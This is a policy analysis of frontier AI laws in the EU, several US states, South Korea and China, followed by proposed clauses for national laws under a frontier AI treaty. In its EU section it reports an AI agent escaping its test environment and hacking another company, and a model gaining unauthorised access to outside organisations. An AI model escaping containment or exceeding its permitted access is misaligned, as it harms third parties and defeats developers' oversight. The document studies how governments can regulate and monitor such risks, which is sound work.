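The European Court of Human Rights could provide a stronger check on Council of Europe members. As Stoyanova notes, the court regularly draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, which can require governments to protect people from private companies. A rejected applicant in Kyiv who lost in the Ukrainian courts could argue before the European court that Ukraine had failed to prevent discrimination by AI. The court could order Ukraine, but not the software company,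 to pay compensation. An applicant in Canada, Japan or the United States could not bring such a case, because those countries are outside the court's jurisdiction.

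## What national laws already require of frontier AI developers

The Council of Europe's convention leaves each government to decide what AI companies must do, so the companies' duties come from national, state and EU laws. A treaty on frontier AI would have to build on these laws, although lawmakers did not write them to implement a treaty. As of December 2026, the main ones are the EU's AI Act, statutes in California, New York and Illinois, South Korea's AI Basic Act and China's rules on generative AI services. New York's law and the first duties under the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027.

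### Thresholds, powers and penalties

Most of these laws identify frontier AI developers by how many arithmetic operations they use to train a model. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 of these chips 100 days.

| Law | Who is covered | Can officials stop a release? | Who may inspect | Maximum penalty |
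|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Strictest duties from 10²⁵ operations, or by designation | Yes | The Commission's AI Office and experts the Commission appoints | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California | 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | No | No inspector named | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Same as California | No, but the developer must first file a disclosure statement | No inspector named | $1 million, then $3 million |
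| Illinois | Same as California | No, but the developer must first file a disclosure statement | A private auditor, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea | 10²⁶ operations, with further conditions | The ministry can order a company to stop a violation | Ministry officials | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| China | Generative AI services for the public, of any size | Yes | The internet regulator and other agencies | Suspension, and fines under other laws |

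In many cases, only the developer knows whether a model exceeds a law's compute threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, counted only three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, from xAI and OpenAI. The count uses outside estimates and is probably too low, because leading developers rarely publish their training compute. California's law requires a state agency to review the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

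### The EU AI Act and its first test

The EU's AI Act applies directly in all member states, and its basic duties begin at 10²³ training operations, according to CSIS. Developers of models above that level must keep technical documents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

Developers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, protect them against cyberattacks, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation among the risks.

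A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. It gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It also calls for outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find qualified experts.

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model, require safeguards and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Its evaluators can also ask for source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum fine of €600 million, based on the limit given in Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement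 phase begins* (2026).

Article 93 lets the European Commission "request" that a developer withdraw a model, and another article lets it fine a developer that ignores the request.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests followed two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both developers had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026).

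Lawyers dispute whether the act covers these incidents, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exclusion cannot cover everything before release, since the act also requires developers to notify the Commission of advanced models they are still building. But that duty doesn't settle whether a developer breaks the act when a test goes wrong. If the exclusion applies to these incidents, the Commission has little power over a model at the stage when both happened.

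According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked the two companies in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what safety practices had changed since. An open letter that month urged the Commission to go beyond requests for information and use its full powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. It also asked the EU to verify developers' claims about compute use and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on self-declarations.

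The EU has also postponed parts of the act, even though it relies on the act to carry out the Council of Europe convention. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It delayed the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, until December 2027.

### California, New York and Illinois

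Suppose a developer in San Francisco with $2 billion in revenue plans to release a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Under California's law, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), it has to do the following:

1. It publishes a "frontier AI framework" on its website. This describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, reduces catastrophic risks, protects the model from theft and manages risks when its own staff use the model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
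2. By the day of release, it publishes summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and explains how far outside evaluators took part.
3. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of risks from internal use.
4. It reports a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

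No official has to approve the framework. If a company breaks its own framework, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The company can change the framework, provided it publishes a justification within 30 days. Companies therefore have an incentive to keep their promises vague. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, points out that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It also accuses each of the three leading developers of retreating from or working around its own commitments.

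California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York then amended its own law to match California's more closely, and cut its maximum fines by 90%, so that a first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million and a later one $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Fines of this size would have little effect on the largest developers.

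New York is stricter in other ways. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires incident reports within 72 hours. A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that identifies its main owners and contacts. This requirement works more like a register than a licensing system, because the act lists no grounds for refusing a statement. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) gives the penalty for not filing as $1,000 a day.

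New York's financial regulator will administer the state's requirements for frontier AI developers. The regulator has broad authority to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so New York could add duties without a new statute.

Illinois copied most of this model in a law its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026) reported that it was the first in the country to require yearly independent audits. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an auditor to check whether the developer follows the law and its own framework. The auditor may see unredacted documents, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment cannot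 depend on the result.

All three states define a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that escapes from a test and hacks another company without injuring anyone might not qualify, although the EU's code covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

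### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models above its compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry. Officials can investigate suspected violations on site and order a company to stop or correct them. Large foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a local representative whom the ministry can hold responsible. The small maximum fine weakens the law, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

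China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China, with no compute threshold. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. Inspectors can require the provider to explain its training data and how its algorithms work, and regulators can suspend the service.

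Of the six sets of rules, China's are the closest to a licensing system for releases, but they mainly address illegal and politically sensitive content. They do not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, however capable it is. Government agencies issued the rules under broader statutes and can therefore revise them more easily than parliament could amend a law.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreign customers' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that companies or researchers have already made public would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

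Until China's final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the technologies on the draft list in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026). This gives China the beginnings of a control list for AI, but the draft regulates exports and sets no safety standard for models that stay in the country.

### American federal practice without a frontier AI statute

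The US government has stopped the release of frontier models without a law written for that purpose. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considered mandatory review of such models before release, but in June it instead issued an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access. A federal testing centre, CAISI, also has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release.

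CSIS reports that on 12 June the government issued an export-control directive barring non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. A company cannot easily check every user's citizenship, and Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result licensing in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

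US export controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the executive wide discretion over what to control and exempts its decisions from the usual rules on judicial review of federal agencies. The executive can therefore act quickly, and its decisions are hard to challenge. But the act contains no safety standard for AI models, so developers cannot tell in advance which tests or safeguards would satisfy the government. The government could use the same power to carry out a treaty, though a later president could quickly stop doing so.

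The White House next reached an accord with AI companies, signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the auditors may start without a common standard. The commitments are voluntary, with no statutory penalty for breaking them.

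| Federal measure | Legal basis | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|
| June order on early access | Executive order | No |
| Directive against Anthropic's models | Export-control powers | Yes |
| September accord | Agreement with companies | No |

Congress could replace this arrangement with a statute. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers from releasing advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. In August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee was planning to consider frontier AI legislation, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for a federal law. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November, so the next Congress may prefer a stricter bill.

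A weak federal law could also remove duties, because it might override the state laws that are the only frontier AI statutes in the United States. The administration has asked Congress to override state AI laws, and California's act does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### Do four measures really recur?

CSIS found that all nine frameworks it compared include four measures: a written safety framework, publication of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. It describes these as an emerging global baseline. But only three of the nine are statutes, those of California, New York and Illinois. The others are a vetoed California bill, two pending state bills, the EU's voluntary code, company commitments made at a summit in Seoul and a proposal by Anthropic.

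The legal texts also show less agreement than the comparison does. The three state laws directly require developers to write and publish a framework, but they require assessment and mitigation mostly through that framework, whose contents the developer chooses. The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce risks, but leaves the written framework and its publication to the voluntary code. South Korea requires developers to assess and mitigate risks and to report the results to the ministry rather than the public. China, which CSIS did not include, assesses services mainly for their content.

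Some details also differ from CSIS's account. It gives Illinois a 15-day deadline for most incident reports, but the act sets 72 hours.

CSIS attributes much of the convergence to the same people and companies taking part in each process. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's vetoed bill and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Because the nine documents are not independent judgements, their similarity is weaker evidence that the measures work. The documents do suggest that negotiators could get developers to accept a duty to write down and publish their safety practices, since the largest developers already do so.

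### What a treaty could not use yet

None of the six laws gives foreign or international inspectors a right of access. The AI Act comes closest, because it lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The Commission could perhaps choose someone from a treaty organisation, but that person would work for the Commission. An auditor in Illinois works under a contract with the developer, which may forbid the auditor to copy or remove documents. American export controls could keep inspectors out, because a directive like the one of June 2026 would bar those who are not US citizens.

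Governments would also need permission to share what developers tell them. California and Illinois allow officials to share incident reports with the state legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but their laws do not mention foreign governments or treaty bodies. New York's act refers more broadly to "other governmental entities", which might include both. Federal officials could forward reports they receive from the states, but the state laws do not require anyone to send them to federal officials.

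ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that federal officials set minimum standards, examine developers directly and be able to order an emergency halt, which would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. Current state laws contain none of these measures. The AI Act comes closer because the Commission can judge whether a developer has reduced risks enough, but its power over unreleased models is disputed.

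The laws also do not require computing providers to report large training runs. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of computing clusters to check who their customers were. Later state laws dropped this duty, and according to CSIS, EU legislators never considered extending the AI Act to computing providers. The American export rule of November 2026 covers some data centres, but it only restricts whom they supply.

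Under current AI laws, officials have only the developer's own figure for its training compute. A data-centre operator knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so officials could use its records to catch a developer that understated its compute. Euratom already cross-checks nuclear companies' reports in this way. The check would miss developers that own their data centres, unless the law required separate records from the chip suppliers.

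## Minimum content of national laws under a frontier AI treaty

A treaty on frontier AI would have to fill the gaps that current national laws leave. Governments began to call for one in the autumn of 2026. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. He thought it was too late to ask for a pause but that new institutions could still set standards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

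In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year. He also wanted independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). These calls do not specify what a parliament would have to enact, though researchers have gone into more detail.

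### Four proposals and their use of national law

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of companies. A state would qualify if its laws met international standards and it could enforce them. One version of those standards would require three kinds of licence:

- for each model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations;
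- for companies that train models above a certain amount of compute;
- for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

A licensed data centre could not rent chips to an unlicensed developer. It would also have to account for every advanced chip it bought and report customers who train frontier models.

Certified states would use trade law to refuse products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also stop exporting AI chips to those states. The organisation could require states to impose these limits as a condition of certification. The limits would then apply to a state that broke the treaty unless governments agreed to exempt it, so they would not depend on the agreement usually needed to punish a violation. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement could collapse if a state with a large market left.

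The proposal keeps international inspectors away from the most advanced companies, because inspectors might learn secrets that help rival states. National regulators would deal with those companies and act as a "firewall". The organisation could monitor companies for a small state that asked for help, but the state would still have to impose the penalties. Two co-authors worked at Microsoft, which would benefit from the firewall, though governments have their own reasons to want one.

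*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations. States would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to an international agency before the runs began. Each state would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities.

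Data-centre owners would have these duties only under national law. However, the draft mentions statutes mainly for restricted research, where each state must empower an agency and pass the laws needed to impose penalties.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, has published a later version, *Summary* (2026), which keeps the same thresholds but gives the United States and China joint control. *Summary* also suggests that both countries start gradually by tracking chips and research at home before they negotiate limits.

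*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty under which developers could exceed a compute threshold if they passed audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Many countries would have to create that power in national law.

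In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (2024), Caputo, Belfield and colleagues look at what one country can do without a treaty. The paper, which came out of a meeting of experts in Oxford, recommends that British law cover foreign companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. Britain would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could, and keep the power to act directly in an emergency.

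Most proposals are more precise about hardware than about statutes. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of them in *How to Catch a GPU*. Seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a register of chip locations, but only two would license developers or users, and only two would require computing providers to check their customers.

### Ten clauses

The table sets out a minimum law. Some clauses come from the published proposals, and others are inferences from the problems of earlier regimes.

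| Clause | Earlier regime that shows the need | Where the clause comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Covered developers and computing providers | Export controls: Malaysia did not know who was importing AI chips | Trager and colleagues |
| 2. Prohibited acts | Export controls: a Malaysian factory legally made centrifuge parts for Libya | Training ban from the *If Anyone Builds It* draft; other offences partly inferred |
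| 3. Authorisation | Ozone: a national cap does not bind an importer without a licensing system | Trager and colleagues; the *If Anyone Builds It* draft |
| 4. Reports of runs and incidents | Ozone: measured HFC-23 emissions far exceeded reported ones | Reports of runs proposed; incident rules inferred |
| 5. Inspectors' access | Chemical weapons: Grenada's act does not oblige owners to admit inspectors | Access from the *If Anyone Builds It* draft; warrants inferred |
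| 6. Trade secrets | Chemical weapons: American companies feared losing theirs | Trager and colleagues; the *If Anyone Builds It* draft |
| 7. Penalties | Refrigerants: the EU had to set a floor under national maximum fines | Duty to punish proposed; amounts inferred |
| 8. Conduct abroad | Chemical weapons: the treaty's clause on nationals abroad omits companies | Foreign companies from Caputo and colleagues; subsidiaries inferred |
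| 9. A staffed authority | Biosafety: only 47% of parties said they had enough staff | Authority proposed; staffing test inferred |
| 10. Updating of thresholds | Chemical weapons: many states did not add the Novichok agents to their laws | International changes proposed; national mechanism inferred |

### Who needs permission, and for what

The law should cover anyone who trains a model above the treaty's compute threshold, whatever the company's revenue. It should also cover operators of computing clusters, and the size at which their duties begin has to fit the training threshold. At roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per H100 chip, clusters would reach three possible thresholds in these times:

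| Cluster | 10²² operations | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 chips | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |

If the treaty requires a licence for training runs of 10²⁴ operations or more, exempting data centres with fewer than 1,000 chips leaves a gap, because 500 chips could finish a run of that size in two months. With a threshold of 10²⁶, the same exemption would be fairly safe. A developer could also split a run between several data centres, so the threshold should apply to the total computing power used for one model.

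National laws need to clearly prohibit "any person" from training or releasing a covered model without authorisation, operating an undeclared cluster, renting chips to an unlicensed developer, or filing a false declaration. A catch-all rule should cover training runs divided or disguised to stay below the threshold.

A minimum law could leave out the research ban in the *If Anyone Builds It* draft. The draft's supporters want the ban because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. But a ban on publishing ideas would face constitutional challenges. In 1979 the American government tried to stop a magazine from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such restrictions violate free speech.

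National laws should require developers to obtain authorisation before training a model and again before releasing it. A licence for release alone comes too late, because a developer can use a model internally for months before release, and a thief can steal it. Officials cannot test a model before it is trained, but they can assess the planned compute, the security of the site and the points at which the developer will pause training for tests.

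According to Scholefield and colleagues, the UK's AI safety institute has acknowledged that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Some researchers would make developers show that a model is safe, while others want tests that could convince policymakers that a model is dangerous. The statute has to assign the burden of proof, because that decides what happens when test results are unclear.

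The national law also has to specify what happens if the authority does not answer an application. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft treats 30 days of silence from the international agency as approval, although the agency can extend the period. The Cartagena Protocol's rule that silence never counts as consent is safer for frontier AI, since an understaffed office would otherwise approve models by default. To protect companies from endless delay, the law could let them ask a court to order a decision.

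### Reports, inspections and secrets

The developer should declare a run before it starts and report the actual compute afterwards. The data centre should separately report how many chips the developer rented and for how long. Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10²⁵ operations, while the data centre reports 30,000 H100 chips for 100 days. Those chips could have performed about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, above a threshold of 10²⁶. The difference gives officials a reason to check the training logs, but it does not prove a violation, because some chips may have stood idle.

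Incident reports should include escapes and near misses even if nobody was hurt. An agent's escape from a test environment may reveal a weakness that other developers share. The law should allow officials to send these reports to other states parties and the treaty organisation, with names and technical details removed where necessary.

Inspectors need a right to enter data centres and developers' offices, examine logs and interview staff. For routine visits, a judge should be able to issue a warrant without suspicion of wrongdoing. Challenge inspections are more difficult because the *If Anyone Builds It* draft gives a state 24 hours to let inspectors into a suspected site, which leaves little time for a court hearing. A probable-cause rule like the one in American chemical weapons law would require a judge on call and a way to show secret intelligence to the court. Export-control rules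 would also have to exempt foreign inspectors.

To protect trade secrets, the draft treaty would have international staff view training data under supervision, with a record of what they open and safeguards against copying. A national law could apply the same rule to model weights, the numbers a developer produces in training, which anyone with enough chips can use to run the model. Officials who leak secrets should face criminal penalties. As the draft requires, the law should also cancel any contract term that stops employees from reporting violations.

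The "firewall" that Trager and colleagues prefer would protect secrets better, but other governments would have to trust a regulator that may want its own country's companies to win. Companies have accepted Euratom's outside inspectors, though its member states are on friendly terms. China and the United States are unlikely to give each other's inspectors similar access at first, so the minimum law should at least let international inspectors check data-centre records and chip counts.

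### Penalties, reach and staff

A fine deters a company only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds what the company gains. If an illegal training run is worth $500 million to a developer and officials catch one in four, the fine has to exceed $2 billion. California's maximum is far lower, and the EU's limit of 3% of turnover would allow such a fine only if the developer's turnover exceeded about $67 billion. The authority therefore also needs the power to stop a run, withdraw a model and suspend a licence, and the law should make deliberate concealment a crime for the managers responsible.

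The law should apply to a state's companies and nationals abroad and hold a parent company responsible for subsidiaries it controls. Otherwise, a developer could open an office in a country with no AI law and train its models there. The effects test of Caputo and colleagues also covers foreign companies, but they warn against applying it too broadly. If every state regulated every developer in the world, a company could face contradictory orders, so it is usually better for a state to accept another regulator's assessment.

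The national authority needs staff who can read training logs and judge test results, and such people can earn far more at the companies they would supervise. Licence fees could pay for competitive salaries. A state with no developers and only a few small data centres could use the monitoring service that Trager and colleagues describe, and keep just a small office to issue orders and fines.

### Thresholds that change within weeks

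The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their lowest thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Two of the researchers they cite think officials might need to revise a threshold every couple of months. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft lets the head of the international agency change one immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the agency's council approves it. If a national ministry took 60 days to amend its regulations, an emergency threshold could expire before it bound any company.

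The simplest solution is a statute that refers to the treaty's threshold "as amended from time to time", but the constitutional doubts in the methyl bromide case suggest that this may not work in the United States. Congress could instead give an American agency its own emergency power and order it to decide within a few days whether to adopt the new threshold, though the agency might refuse to adopt it.

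If the compute threshold falls during a training run, the law should require the company to pause and apply for permission, but it should not punish anyone for operations that were legal at the time. The law should also allow the threshold to rise. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a treaty that raises its compute limit in steps as the risks decline.

### One model in three states

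Suppose a treaty requires authorisation for any training run of 10²⁶ operations or more. Aster, a fictional developer based in state A, trains a model on 30,000 H100 chips rented in state B for 100 days, then releases it through a subsidiary in state C.

| Stage | Only A has the full law | A, B and C have it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Aster must apply to A | Aster applies to A, and B's data centre checks its licence |
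| During training | A relies on Aster's own records | B's data centre reports the chips, and B's inspectors can enter |
| Release | A can fine Aster but cannot remove the model from servers in C | C can stop the release |

If only A has the law and Aster declares 8 × 10²⁵ operations, A's officials can demand Aster's contract with the data centre and perhaps discover that the figure is false. They cannot inspect the chips or compel the data centre to answer. If they discover the violation during the run, they can order Aster to stop. But Aster's founders could already have transferred the project to an independent company in B, and A's law would then reach only the founders who are A's nationals.

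At the release stage, the weights can go from B to C without passing through A. A can punish Aster for what its subsidiary does and tell internet providers in A to block the service. But if the subsidiary publishes the weights for anyone to download, A cannot recover them, even by imposing a large fine.

If all three states have the law, B's data centre reports figures that contradict Aster's declaration. B passes them to A, which suspends the authorisation, and B orders the data centre to stop the run. C refuses to allow the release. All of this depends on a clause that lets the three authorities share confidential reports.

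With three laws, each authority might also assume that another has tested the model, or Aster might have to apply three times. The treaty should therefore name a lead authority, probably A's, because Aster's managers and technical staff are in A. B and C would recognise A's decision but keep an emergency power to stop training or release. EU countries already accept each other's licences for dual-use exports.

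If only one more state passes the law, B would probably be more useful than C. B can stop the model from being created, while Aster could replace C with almost any other country.

### Identical text or a common minimum

If every state passed an identical statute, companies would find it harder to look for lenient wording. But states have different courts, search rules and criminal codes, so a copied clause may not work as intended in every state, as *Bond v. United States* showed.

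A common minimum works better for procedures and penalties, but the technical annex should be identical in every state's law. Scholefield and colleagues report a disagreement over whether a compute threshold should count only the initial training or also later improvements and use of the model. If one state counted all of these and another counted only the initial training, the same model could need authorisation in the first state and be exempt in the second. States would also need the same definitions of a chip cluster and a reportable incident.

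### Before or after ratification

States that host frontier AI developers, large data centres or chip factories should have their implementing law ready before they ratify the treaty. A state that ratifies first can spend years in breach, as the United States did with chemical inspections. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft sets a 120-day deadline for moving chips, and a government that still had to get a law through parliament would have no realistic chance of meeting it.

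Parliament can include a commencement clause, so that the law takes effect only when the treaty does, or when certain other states have passed their own laws. This answers the usual objection that a country would restrict its own companies while its rivals waited. States without relevant industries could have a year or two after ratification to pass their laws, so that they do not hold up the treaty.

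If the state withdraws from the treaty, the law should continue to bind companies until parliament repeals it, whatever notice period the treaty requires. Finke recommends four months' notice, because parties may need to respond to an outsider building a frontier data centre, and the fastest one took about four months to build. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large clusters.

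### Outside review or self-report

Self-reports take little effort and governments accept them easily, but they reveal little about enforcement, as counts of chemical weapons laws and ozone licensing systems show. The closest model for outside review is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries with weak controls. According to Trager and colleagues, 36% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2012 and 76% in 2022, though they caution that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell. The task force also assesses results separately from the text of the law, and reviewers of AI laws should do the same by examining a sample of licences, inspections and fines.

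Reviewing a regulator exposes fewer company secrets than inspecting a developer, so states may accept it sooner. A review can also lead to practical help for the regulator. After the UN's aviation agency audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to train its officials.

A powerful state's law would be the hardest to reject. Under MIRI's version, the United States and China would govern the treaty by unanimous consent, so neither could easily lose a vote about its own law. A certifying body that could never reject either country's law would mostly discipline smaller countries. Publishing the reviewers' findings before governments vote would at least make it embarrassing to overrule them.

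### Trade limits on states without the law

Trade limits gave countries a reason to join the Montreal Protocol. Trager and colleagues cite research that found treaties more effective when they include enforcement through trade or finance. They think AI trade limits could satisfy World Trade Organization rules, which allow exceptions for safety and security. A government may have to show that a limit has an important purpose, helps achieve it, and restricts trade no more than a reasonable alternative would.

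Limits on chips are more practical than limits on all products designed with AI from uncertified states. Customs officers can recognise a server, and very few companies make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. But an officer cannot tell whether an engineer used such AI to design a car part. A ban that covered all these products would be easy to evade and to abuse for protectionism.

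The *If Anyone Builds It* draft would normally approve chip sales between parties and refuse sales to everyone else. This would punish a government that merely lacks legal drafters as much as one that rejects the treaty. A grace period and free monitoring would make the rule fairer. The large powers would also have to apply the rule to their own companies, or developing countries would have good reason to see it as another supplier cartel.

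### Does every state need the law?

Few states host frontier developers, so asking nearly 200 parliaments to pass laws governing them may seem wasteful. The biosafety projects produced many drafts that never became working systems. Finke assumes that a treaty between NATO members and China could work even if some countries with much weaker AI industries stayed out. If the participating states controlled the supply of new chips, most other countries could not train a frontier model.

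In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that a halt must extend to all countries. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US-China agreement without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years. They expect most states to follow if both countries join, but concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

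Koopmanschap and Barten support their case by citing an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips already produced worldwide. Researchers traced 15.7 million to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Satellites can reliably find data centres with roughly 10,000 H100 chips or more, but smaller ones look much like other buildings. If better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs, hidden clusters will matter more.

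Model weights are even easier to move. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that if catastrophically dangerous models existed, officials would have to monitor even small clusters capable of running them. Some significant countries have no relevant law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found none in South Africa, which withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026.

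Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the treaty itself in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, stressing that AI could greatly increase a state's power. If so, governments have a strong motive to cheat, which more national laws would not remove. A government can hide a military project from its own regulator, so these laws are much better suited to controlling companies than to restraining the state that enforces them.

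Most countries could start with a shorter law, as countries without chemical plants do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would prohibit unauthorised training and release, require importers to register AI chips, set penalties and let officials share information with other states parties. Only countries with developers, large data centres or chip factories urgently need all ten clauses. Stolen weights could still reach a country with the short law over the internet, but its police could seize the servers and prosecute whoever ran the model.
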